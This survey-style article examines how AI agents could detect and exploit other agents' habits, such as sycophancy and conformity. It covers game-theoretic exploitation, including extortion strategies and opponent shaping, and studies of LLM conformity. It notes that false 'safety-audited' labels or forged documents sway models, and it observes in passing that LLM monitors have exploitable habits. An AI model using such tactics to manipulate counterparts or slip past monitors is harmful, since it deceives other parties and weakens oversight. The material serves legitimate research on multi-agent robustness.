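# AI agents that learn and exploit the behavioral quirks of other AI agents

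## What it means for one AI agent to exploit another's habits

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, together with the instructions and tools that let it take actions over several steps, such as searching a database, writing to a supplier and placing an order. These agents increasingly deal with one another, and each has habits. One agent lowers its price whenever a buyer complains, for example, and another drops a correct objection as soon as somebody contradicts it. Can an agent learn such a habit in its counterpart (the other agent in the interaction, whether rival, trading partner or colleague) and profit from it? The answer depends partly on game theory and partly on experiment. The question is easy to confuse with the simpler one of whether strong agents beat weak ones.

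### Where agents meet

Exploitation is easiest to see in trade. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in ordinary English. Nobody intervened once bargaining began, so any habit of conceding, by buyer or seller, directly affected the price.

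Agents can also compete without communicating. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one hidden bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. A bidder that expects its rivals to bid no more than $60 need only bid slightly more. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) uses this auction as its example of an environment that consists partly of other agents, which may all be revising their methods at the same time.

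Agents that collaborate can still have conflicting interests. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) study agents that serve different users but share a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. An agent that never insists on its user's preferences may leave that user with a dinner the others chose. Agents that work together also often see how the others behave, and *Trilemma* (2026) investigates whether agents that act for different employees build a model of their colleagues from past actions.

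Other systems may also review an agent's work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents working on a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A grader checked the proofs they submitted, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. A checker that is itself a language model has habits of its own.

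### Dispositions

A disposition, or quirk, is a regular tendency in an agent's behavior that another agent could in principle detect. The term "disposition" comes from psychology, where it refers to the underlying tendencies that shape people's responses in social situations (*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 2026). For an AI agent, a pattern in its behavior is enough to count as a disposition, and the pattern can be quite exact. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) uses two numbers to describe how a model plays repeated games of trust: how often it cooperates after the other player has cooperated, and how often it cooperates after the other player has not. An agent that learned those two numbers would know a good deal about how to play against the model.

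An agent's habits belong to the whole agent, not only to the model inside it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) treats readiness to give way as partly a property of the interaction, because it depends on the number of turns and whether the agent gets a chance to reconsider. But a company may run the same model with the same instructions in thousands of conversations at once, so what another agent learns in one conversation may hold in the others.

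Three dispositions come up often. One is sycophancy, which means giving in to another party's stated view or wish despite having a better answer. Suppose a purchasing agent has looked up a printer and found that shops sell it for $200. The seller's agent replies that $260 is normal and that any dealer would confirm it. The purchasing agent apologizes for its mistake and pays $260. The popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, concerned answers that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Between agents, the other agent takes the user's place. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes politeness, warmth and genuine agreement unless they cause the model to lose its independent judgment. The purchasing agent could therefore thank the seller warmly without being sycophantic, as long as it didn't abandon the price it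 had found and overpay by $60.

Stubbornness is keeping a position when evidence or incentives favor changing it. For example, a seller's agent might list a bicycle at $80, see three similar ones sell for $50, and still answer every offer with "$80" until the listing expires. Researchers use several terms for related behavior. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) uses "choice-supportive bias" for a model's attachment to its first answer, and *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses "belief inertia" for an agent's tendency to hold on to a belief despite what it observes. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) counts how often an agent chooses a different color from most of its neighbors in a network, but this measure doesn't fit the definition because it also counts agents that have a good reason to hold out.

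*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) separates two requirements, which gives a reason to treat sycophancy and stubbornness as distinct problems rather than opposite ends of one scale. A model is independent of pressure if its answers stay the same when somebody adds a claim of authority, and responsive to evidence if its answers change when the evidence does. An agent can fail both requirements, for example by ignoring a price list and deferring to a dealer who boasts of his experience.

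Prompt sensitivity is a change in behavior caused by a prompt's wording, order or language while the task stays the same. For example, an agent comparing two equally good office-cleaning quotes at the same price picks whichever comes first in the message, and picks the other if the order is reversed. This is different from randomness. *When Stability Fails* (2026) distinguishes steadiness over repeated runs of one prompt from consistency across prompts that ask for much the same thing, and a model may have the first without the second. A cleaning firm that noticed the pattern could exploit this steadiness by making sure its quote came first. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that prompt sensitivity persists in better models but takes other forms, such as sensitivity to the output format or the available tools.

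### From habit to gain

One AI agent exploits another when it learns the other's habits from evidence about that agent and uses them to gain at the other's expense. For example, a seller's agent might ask $80 for a bicycle and always settle halfway between its asking price and the buyer's first bid. A buyer's agent can exploit this habit only if four conditions hold.

1. **Stable disposition.** The seller settles halfway in this sale as it did in earlier ones.
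2. **Detection.** The buyer picks the halfway rule out of what it has seen of the seller.
3. **Prediction.** The buyer works out that a first bid of $40 will lead to a price of $60, and a first bid of $20 to a price of $50.
4. **Gain.** The buyer opens at $20 and keeps $10 that the seller would otherwise have had.

Detection and prediction together make up opponent modeling. The opening bid of $20 is the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff if the prediction is right. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) describes a similar sequence for a single round of a repeated game: the history of play, a forecast, the best response to that forecast, the action the model actually takes, and the payoff it gets. The sequence can break at any step, so evidence about one step is weak evidence about the next.

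An agent can have a real habit that the agent positioned to profit from it cannot detect. A laboratory can put one question to a model a thousand times, but a buyer may see only six messages from a seller, and even a seller with no fixed rule will sometimes settle halfway twice in a row. An apparent habit can also be produced by the test itself. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that a measured profile describes a model only to the extent that it recurs across questions, framings and tasks. The classic example of the problem is people who agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content.

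An agent can detect another agent's habit without being able to predict what it will do. A buyer may correctly judge that a seller is soft, for example, and still not know what the price will be after a bid of $20. The buyer may also predict the price correctly without detecting the habit, because it expects halfway deals from everybody or because somebody told it the rule. Xie and colleagues give the model only the history of play in some tests and facts about the opponent in others. Comparing the results separates the model's ability to work out such facts from its ability to use them.

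People can often easily use a prediction about someone to their advantage, but Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that we can't assume language models will do the same. In their example, an opponent plays Rock in every round of rock-paper-scissors. An agent may predict Rock each time and still play all three moves equally often. That mixture protects it against any opponent, but earns nothing on average against this one. This agent has what Riemer and colleagues call "literal theory of mind", the ability to predict others, but not "functional theory of mind", the ability to adapt to them.

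In bargaining, an agent that has learned what its counterpart wants can also fail to exploit that knowledge by granting the counterpart's wishes. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, therefore score each new offer on whether it moves toward what the agent believes the counterpart wants and whether the agent also gains on its own priorities. A concession without a matching gain is accommodation, even if the agent is well informed about its counterpart.

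An agent's payoffs can also improve while its forecasts of the other agent stay poor, so a gain does not show that it predicts well. Xie and colleagues use a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places, where the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. A seeker that thinks there is a 51 percent chance the hider is on the left will go left, as will one that puts the chance at 99 percent. A seeker may also succeed without forecasting, by repeating a choice that won and switching after a loss.

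### Exploitation or plain superiority

Suppose one buyer's agent regularly pays less than the others. It may have learned the sellers' habits, or it may just be good at buying bicycles.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, distinguish transitive strength, where a player that beats B also beats everyone B beats, from cyclic advantage, where Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock. Most games of interest mix the two. They picture this mixture as a spinning top, with height representing strength and width representing the cycles at each level. The top narrows toward the tip because they expect differences of style to matter less among the strongest players. If that is right, there is most scope for exploitation among agents of middling strength. *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (2020)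 describes a purely transitive dice game in which choosing the six is always best, so knowing the opponent's choice may save some calculation but cannot lead to a better choice.

A gain counts as exploitation only if it meets three conditions: the agent's strategy changes with the counterpart, the change follows evidence about that counterpart, and the same strategy does worse against others. Suppose a second bicycle seller also settles halfway but breaks off talks if the first bid is under half the asking price. A bid of $40 buys the bicycle from either seller for $60. A bid of $20 buys it for $50 from the first seller but gets nothing from the second. A buyer that opens at $20 with everyone is just a hard bargainer. A buyer that opens at $20 with the first seller and $40 with the second, after seeing how each dealt with earlier buyers, meets all three conditions.

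In this test, "strategy" means the rule behind an agent's moves. An agent that always copies its counterpart's last move will behave differently with different counterparts, but it follows the same rule with all of them and has learned nothing about any of them. Sometimes the learning happens outside the agent that plays. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) studies selectors that choose which model plays each round against an unknown opponent and adjust that choice based on the results. The test applies to the selectors in this case because they do the learning.

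The part about evidence guards against coincidence, since agents vary their play for many reasons, including a changed word in their instructions. A good check is to swap the histories, so that the buyer sees the second seller's record while it faces the first. Its opening bid should then follow the record.

A lower score against other opponents proves little on its own, because any strategy looks good against a weak opponent. A more useful comparison is with what the best response to each opponent would have earned, and Riemer and colleagues define a measure along these lines. For example, suppose three rock-paper-scissors opponents each repeat a different move, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. An agent that always plays Paper gives the best response to Rock. It ties against Paper, one point short of the best response, and loses to Scissors, two points short. The average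 shortfall over the three opponents is one point a round. In the dice game the average shortfall is zero, so there is nothing to exploit.

The test excludes some behavior that may look like exploitation. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso uses, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In the last round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. An agent that betrays a trusting counterpart in that round gains points and leaves the counterpart with none, but it needs no knowledge of that counterpart, so the betrayal fails the test. Exploiting a weakness that all language models share also fails. If every seller's agent settled halfway, opening at $20 would work against all of them and would look exactly like skill. That would still be a concern, but it would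 not show that one agent had learned another's habits.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Theory can show when knowledge of another agent is worth having and how much an ideal learner could gain from it, but not whether any existing agent learns this way. Measuring agents' dispositions can help show whether there is something stable to learn, provided the measurements cover more than scores. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a person who changes his mind because the evidence has changed differs from one who does so to satisfy authority, and a count of right answers may not distinguish the two.

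In controlled games against scripted opponents, which are programs that follow a fixed rule, the experimenter knows the opponent's habit is stable because the experimenter wrote the rule. In simple games the experimenter can also calculate the best response, so any shortfall is due to the player. The drawback is that a script may be far easier to predict than a language model. Prediction tests can more easily use real models and can show that an agent has worked out what another will do, but they don't measure whether it gains from that knowledge. Negotiation experiments measure the gain in money, but they seldom have a known best response, and a good price may result from fluency, patience or a high opening demand rather than from exploiting a habit.

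When researchers train or optimize an opponent against one particular agent, they measure how much there was to gain by exploiting that agent. A win shows that the weakness exists, but the opponent may have needed thousands of practice rounds to learn how to exploit it, and no agent gets that many in an ordinary sale.

Simulated markets and businesses come closest to real use and can show whether agents look for each other's habits without being asked, but they also make causes hardest to separate. In two of its four parallel markets, Project Deal randomly assigned each participant a stronger or a weaker Claude model. Random assignment lets researchers test whether the stronger model got better prices. To test whether it did so by learning the weaker model's habits, they would have to vary what each agent could see of its counterpart's past behavior.

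## Theory: inferring an opponent's type and profiting from it

Game theorists had a method for exploiting an unfamiliar opponent decades before language-model agents existed. This method, type-based reasoning, assumes that the opponent is one of several known types and uses its moves to infer which. A type specifies, for any history of play, the probability of each possible next action. The learner starts with a prior probability for each type. After every move, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward the types that made the move likely, then plays the best response to its updated beliefs.

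*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) places this method among seven families of methods for modelling other agents. Policy reconstruction builds a model of the opponent from its moves, without starting from a list of types. It can capture almost any habit, but it may need many observations. Classification gives the opponent a label such as "aggressive", and the agent can then use a strategy prepared for that label. Plan recognition infers a goal from a series of actions, as when a seller guesses from a buyer's questions that the buyer might need a bicycle by Friday. Recursive reasoning simulates the opponent's reasoning. Of the other two families, one uses graphs of what influences an opponent's decisions, and the other models whole teams.

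The advantage of type-based reasoning is speed. If the opponent's true type is on the list of candidates, a few observations may be enough to identify it. That would suit a buyer's agent that sees only six messages from a seller but has dealt with the same underlying model many times.

An agent can also learn to exploit opponents without explicitly modeling them. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains a player against varied opponents that are hard to exploit, until it can adjust its play to a new opponent after a few games. The player does not output predictions of its opponent's moves, so a prediction test could miss this ability.

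### A copier in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An agent faces an opponent that is equally likely to be a random player or a copier. The random player chooses each move a third of the time. The copier repeats the agent's last move 90 percent of the time and plays each of the other two moves 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the agent plays Rock and the opponent plays Rock in the next round. A copier does this with probability 0.9 and a random player with probability 1/3, so the odds that the opponent is a copier rise by a factor of 2.7, from 1:1 to 2.7:1. A second copy raises them to 7.3:1 and a third to 19.7:1, or a probability of about 95 percent. A failure to copy multiplies the odds by 0.15, so three copies and one miss leave the probability at about 75 percent.

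If the agent's last move was Rock, it should play Paper. Against the copier, Paper wins 90 percent of the time, ties 5 percent and loses 5 percent, for an average of 0.85 points a round. The agent should then play Scissors, then Rock, and so on around the cycle. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) uses rock-paper-scissors as its main example of a game in which a calculating player can beat an imitator every time.

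The agent can act before it is certain of the opponent's strategy. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a method in which the agent responds to the average of the strategies the opponent might be using, weighted by their probabilities. After the opponent has copied the agent's last move three times, this average strategy copies it 87 percent of the time, and the agent's best response earns an expected 0.81 points.

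To detect an opponent's habit, an agent has to look for the right pattern. Fictitious play, an early form of policy reconstruction, counts how often the opponent has made each move. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, if the agent plays all three moves equally often, an opponent that copies the agent's previous move does too, so its counts look random. The counts also look random for an opponent that plays Rock, Paper and Scissors in strict rotation, an example from *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023). The agent can detect the copying only if it counts the opponent's replies to each of its own previous moves separately. But the number of separate counts grows quickly as the agent tracks more rounds, because one round has nine possible outcomes and three rounds have 729.

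Weak habits take far longer to detect. If a copier repeats the last move only 40 percent of the time, the best response to it earns 0.1 points a round, and the agent would typically need about 300 rounds to become 95 percent sure of the habit. An agent that negotiates a single sale will never get that much evidence.

### How exploiting exposes the exploiter

The example so far makes exploitation look too easy. Every move earns zero on average against a random player, so the agent can treat every opponent as a copier from the second round on without losing anything on average. Learning an opponent's type matters only if some opponents would punish the agent for treating them as copiers.

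An anticipator predicts each move in the agent's cycle and plays the move that beats it, so the agent loses a point every round. If the opponent is a copier with probability *p* and an anticipator with probability *q*, the cycle earns an average of 0.85*p* − *q* points per round. The agent should use the cycle only if *q* is less than 0.85*p*.

The agent does worse if it has left the anticipator off its list. An anticipator could copy the agent three times, giving away three points, and then start to win. The agent's confidence that it faces a copier would fall from 95 percent to 75, 31 and then 6 percent. But the agent would never change its play, because the cycle is the best response to the two types on its list as long as it gives the copier any probability. It would grow more certain that its opponent was random and its losses were bad luck, and it would keep losing a point a round.

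Albrecht and Stone identify this as a general weakness of type-based reasoning. Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with one another, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong. One remedy is to test whether the favored type fits the evidence. A random player has a 1 in 729 chance of winning six given rounds in a row, so after six straight losses the agent might reject both of its types and return to random play.

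Exploitation can go wrong because the opponent is deceptive or because the agent's model of the opponent is inaccurate. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) treats protection against each as a separate requirement.

### Exploitation without risk

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero, and its only equilibrium strategy, as Czarnecki and colleagues note, is to play the three moves at random with equal probability.

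A strategy's exploitability is how far its average payoff could fall below the game's value against an opponent that knows the strategy. Equal random play has an exploitability of zero, and the cycle has one of one point a round. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) proposed that agents keep their exploitability below a chosen limit, because many opponent modelers could do arbitrarily badly against an opponent they cannot model. For example, an agent could follow the cycle in a randomly chosen tenth of rounds and play randomly in the rest. Per round, it would earn 0.085 points from the copier and lose at most 0.1 to an anticipator.

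Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, proved that an agent can sometimes exploit its opponent without risk, overturning their own earlier conjecture. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that for this to be possible, the opponent must make what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts, by playing a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's.

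A small change to rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Suppose the opponent may also forfeit a round, which gives the agent a point. An agent that plays randomly gains this point without risk, and can then risk it by playing Paper against a suspected copier. If the opponent has foreseen this, the agent loses the point and is back to zero. The algorithms keep a running total of such gifts, and one of them waits to switch to a full best response until the total covers the most the agent could lose by switching. The total excludes lucky wins because an agent that risked those too would fall below zero on average over many matches, since its unlucky matches would have no winnings to offset the losses.

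Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (2025) confirms that equal random play fixes the average payoff at zero whatever the other player does. Every strategy, including the copier's, is therefore a best response to it. The agent can profit from the copier only by abandoning equilibrium play, which makes the agent exploitable too.

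Exploiting an opponent can bring more gain for the same risk in other games than in rock-paper-scissors. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, study Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker. They calculate a hedged strategy by assuming that the opponent follows the agent's model of it half the time and otherwise plays freely. Against one opponent with many slight weaknesses, this strategy captured 46 percent of the gain from a full best response with only 6 percent of the full best response's exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a strategy with 6 percent of that exploitability captures only 6 percent of the gain.

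Li and Huang's agent acts only on habits that pass a statistical test. Before it uses a new strategy, it calculates the most that strategy could lose on average and rejects it if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the agent's profit, but it cannot raise the expected loss above that limit. Against 24 scripted opponents, the agent eventually earned 6.2 times as much as a more cautious method that held back until it had enough evidence to exploit an opponent fully.

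This guarantee depends on checking every possible continuation of the game, which is feasible for small card games but not for haggling in ordinary English. Trade also isn't zero-sum, since both sides can gain from a deal. For such games, *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests hedging by assuming that each opponent behaves as the agent's model predicts only with some probability, though someone still has to supply the model and the payoffs.

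### Level-k reasoning

The copier, the agent that exploits it and the anticipator differ in how far ahead they think. Game theorists describe these differences using level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering what the other player will do. A level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. If the level-0 habit is to play Rock, level 1 plays Paper, level 2 plays Scissors and level 3 plays Rock again.

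A player does best by reasoning exactly one level above its opponent, so the opponent's level is itself a disposition worth learning. A level-2 player, for example, chooses Scissors and loses to an opponent who simply plays Rock.

Albrecht and Stone report that researchers fitted one version of the model, in which each player expects a mixture of lower-level opponents, to a large collection of human play and estimated an average reasoning depth of 1.5 levels. They also report that artificial players in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in negotiation gained little from reasoning beyond level 2. These methods usually assume that the opponent chooses well given its beliefs, so they poorly predict an agent that picks a cleaning firm because its quote came first.

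### Extortion

An agent can also exploit an opponent that learns by teaching it to give in. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how to do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The example below uses the same payoffs as Affonso's version of the game.

Press and Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. An extortion strategy sets this relation so that the player using it gets a larger share of the gains. In the version below, the extortioner gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 for every point the other player gains above it. The strategy needs to remember only the last round.

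| Last round | Extortioner's points | Other player's points | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the other player defected | 0 | 5 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the extortioner defected | 5 | 0 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The proof of the three-to-one split starts with the extortioner's points above 1 minus three times the other player's points above 1. For the four rows, this difference is −4, −13, 7 and 0. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move is −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0, which are the same four numbers divided by 26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The original four numbers must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner's points above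 1 average three times the other player's, however the other player behaves.

If the other player always cooperates, it averages 1.91 points a round and the extortioner averages 3.73. If it always defects, both average 1. A player that adjusts its behavior toward higher payoffs will therefore move toward full cooperation, even though it gets far less than the 3 points it would earn with a fair partner.

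Extorting every counterpart isn't exploitation in the sense used here, because it requires no knowledge of the particular counterpart. An agent that extorted only counterparts it had seen give way, and cooperated with the rest, would qualify. Extortion also requires that the players have something to gain from cooperation. *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2018) proves that ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no zero-determinant strategies.

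The victim can refuse to submit to extortion, as Press and Dyson recognized. Defecting instead of submitting lowers the victim's score by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. If the extortioner eventually relents and cooperates fairly, the victim earns 1.09 points a round more than it would by submitting, so it recovers its losses in about as many rounds as it refused. Press and Dyson argued that once the victim understands what the extortioner is doing, the game becomes an ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off, but an agent that always gives way under pressure cannot threaten to do so.

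Another reply concerns populations in which successful strategies spread. Two extortioners each get 1 point when they meet, because each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. In a population of extortioners, a single unconditional cooperator would earn 1.91, more than the extortioners around it. With only these two strategies, the population settles at four extortioners for every five cooperators.

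Extortioners fare worse against tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move. Tit for tat holds an extortioner to 1 point but earns 3 with other tit-for-tat players, so extortioners cannot spread where it is common. Copying an opponent's last move loses 0.85 points a round in rock-paper-scissors but protects a player here, so whether a disposition is a weakness depends on the game.

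### Shaping how an opponent learns

Extortion works on learners without looking at how they learn, whereas opponent shaping targets the learning process. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which applies to agents that improve through many small adjustments. An ordinary learner treats the other player's behavior as fixed and makes whatever adjustment would raise its own payoff. A LOLA agent first predicts the other player's next adjustment, then uses that prediction to choose its own.

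Let V₁ and V₂ be the payoffs of the agent and its counterpart, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings they adjust. LOLA changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where η is the size of the counterpart's learning step. An ordinary learner uses only ∂V₁/∂θ₁, the direct effect of its setting on its own payoff. The added product measures how much the counterpart's setting matters to the agent, multiplied by how much the agent's setting alters what the counterpart learns.

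In a simple case of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent always defects after a defection and cooperates half the time after cooperation. The counterpart cooperates at random half the time and adjusts that rate to increase its own score. Rewarding cooperation more often directly lowers the agent's score (∂V₁/∂θ₁ is −0.75), so an ordinary learner would do it less. But the other two derivatives are each 3, so if η is 0.2, the whole expression is −0.75 + 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.05. The LOLA agent therefore rewards cooperation more often, because the counterpart will learn to cooperate more.

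Shaping can benefit the counterpart too, so it need not be exploitation. For example, two LOLA agents that play each other often arrive at something like tit for tat. But an agent could use the same calculation to teach a counterpart to accept poor terms, and researchers have trained shaping agents with selfish aims as well as cooperative ones.

A LOLA agent must know or estimate its counterpart's payoffs and how the counterpart learns. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, and it learns only from the text in front of it or from saved notes, so the equation doesn't apply directly to two such models haggling over a bicycle. A buyer could still teach a seller's agent that complaints lead to sales, but there is no theoretical formula for how quickly the agent would learn this.

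### What theory leaves open

All these methods need some regularity in the opponent, whether a fixed type, a level of reasoning or a rule for learning. Albrecht and Stone list opponents that change their behavior among the field's main unsolved problems, along with finding out which features of a situation an opponent responds to. Both problems are serious for language models. Each customer can add its own instructions, and a small change in wording may produce a different type, so the list of types might not be short even though only a few companies supply the most widely used models. Whether a model stays the same type from one conversation to the next has to be measured.

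The theory also doesn't show that a language model reasons this way. A model might recognize a copier after three rounds because it has read about copiers, without calculating any odds. It might also identify the copier and then fail to play Paper, which is the gap between prediction and adaptation that Riemer and colleagues warned about. Rock-paper-scissors experiments with language models test this directly. An agent that can write and run code could do the arithmetic exactly, but it would still have to suspect that its counterpart had a habit and decide which types to consider.

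## Measurements of sycophancy, stubbornness and prompt sensitivity in language models

An agent can exploit a counterpart's habit only if the habit lasts long enough for the agent to learn it. Researchers have looked for such habits by contradicting models, rewording their tasks and having them play games repeatedly. They found large differences between models. They also found that the same model may yield in one task and hold its position in another, so acting on a label like "pushover" is risky.

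### Conformity to a wrong majority

Conformity means shifting one's answer toward what others say, because of social pressure or real uncertainty. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the length of a line after a group of actors all named the same wrong match. People went along with the group on about 32 percent of these trials. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ran a version of this experiment on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

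Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it answered correctly, it was given the question again in a fresh conversation, below the answers of seven scripted participants who all picked the same wrong letter and gave no reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these repeated questions on which the model switched to the group's answer. The nine tasks ranged from a text version of Asch's line-comparison test to science questions and logic puzzles.

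The 12 models conformed 13.3 percent of the time on average. The six that could solve at least 70 percent of the questions on their own conformed 10.4 percent of the time. When Soffer and colleagues asked all the models to write out their reasoning before answering, the average fell to 6.7 percent.

Conformity rates varied widely across models and tasks. The smallest Llama model conformed 40.8 percent of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9 percent. Models also tended to conform most on the tasks they found hardest. To check this, Soffer and colleagues ranked the tasks for each model by how badly the other 11 models did on them, and the ranking predicted where the model would conform. A single model could conform more than 60 percent of the time on one task and almost never on another. An exploiter would therefore need to know a model's weak subjects as well as its average conformity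 rate.

The participants' supposed identity also mattered. Soffer and colleagues added one sentence to the model's instructions assigning the model to a group, then labeled each participant as a member of that group or another one.

| Groups | Conformity when the wrong majority is from the model's own group | Conformity when it is from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, with no meaning attached | 16.4% | 4.2% |
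| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3 percent. The rates for human majorities and for majorities from the model's own family don't differ from it by more than chance could explain. The meaningless colors had the strongest effect, cutting conformity by two-thirds when the majority belonged to the other group.

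In Asch's experiment, one participant who gave the right answer cut conformity to about 5.5 percent, but a single correct participant made no difference to the models on average. If that participant came from the other group, models followed their own group's wrong answer more often, 21.4 percent of the time. Labeling the majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited raised conformity to 19.6 percent, and labeling it as lacking this status lowered conformity to 6.2 percent. The models could not verify these labels, so another agent could claim whichever one worked best. But most of the group effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so this tactic may fail against agents that reason first.

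In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna found that conformity can be far more common when agents see each other's reasoning. In teams made up of copies of one small model, agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5 percent of the time.

Several newer models almost never yield to a bare contradiction. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, asked 18 models questions about short fictional passages and measured how often a model dropped a correct answer because another agent asserted the wrong one. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol never did. GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, did so 58 percent of the time. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 38 percent of the time, more often than the older Llama 3.3 70B (13 percent), so an exploiter could not reliably predict from a model's age how easily it would yield.

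Forged documents most often misled the models that best resisted bare assertions, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between the two weaknesses. Resistance to assertion therefore doesn't indicate general resistance to being misled.

Wang and Mannby also show that noise is easy to mistake for conformity. In a test of 13 models, they removed the passage after the model's first answer. Llama 3.1 8B then abandoned its correct answer on all 180 questions when another agent contradicted it, but it also abandoned 105 of them when no agent did, presumably because it was now guessing. When the passage stayed in context, 12 of the 13 models kept every correct answer, even under the strongest pressure applied in that condition. A purchasing agent with a price list in its context may therefore be much harder to sway than one that relies on memory.

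### Giving way when certain and when unsure

A purchasing agent that accepts a seller's claim about printer prices may be sycophantic, or it may not know what printers cost and treat the claim as information. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MUSE, a method for distinguishing these cases by measuring how sure a model is before anyone contradicts it.

In the first stage, the model answers the same question up to 100 times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. If *p* is the share of replies that give a particular answer, the model's uncertainty is the entropy

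H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over all the answers. If every reply agrees, H is 0. A 90–10 split between two answers gives 0.47, an even split gives 1, and an even split among four answers gives 2.

In the second stage, the model chooses from four options, one of which is correct. The tester then suggests a fifth option, which is always wrong, and asks the model to choose between its first answer and the new one. Guo and colleagues count a switch as sycophancy if H was 0 and as uncertainty-driven conformity if H was higher. They tested seven models on medical, economics and business questions. The table gives some of the contrasts.

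| Model and subject | Switched when certain | Switched when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4, economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4, medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, medical diagnosis | 48.9% | 67.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, business | 4.9% | 4.6% |

An exploiter should treat these models differently. Suppose a seller's agent gains $60 if contradicting the buyer works and loses $10 in goodwill if it fails. The seller profits on average only if contradiction works more than one time in seven. If the rates in the table carried over to haggling, the seller should contradict a buyer that behaved like Llama only where the buyer is unsure. It would gain about $44 per attempt there, but lose about $5 per attempt where the buyer is certain. If the buyer behaved like Qwen, the seller should contradict it about everything.

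That second strategy requires much more knowledge. Guo and colleagues' figures imply that Llama was unsure on only about 4 percent of the economics questions, and a seller can't tell which ones from a single confident reply. It could find them by repeating its questions over hundreds of conversations with the same model, but not in a single sale.

The two weaknesses also call for different defenses. Looking up the price can protect an agent that yields only when unsure, but it won't help one that abandons what it knows, like the purchasing agent that had already found the $200 printer and still paid $260. Yielding when unsure is not always a mistake, because a seller's claim carries some information. The buyer errs only if it gives too much weight to a party that profits from being believed.

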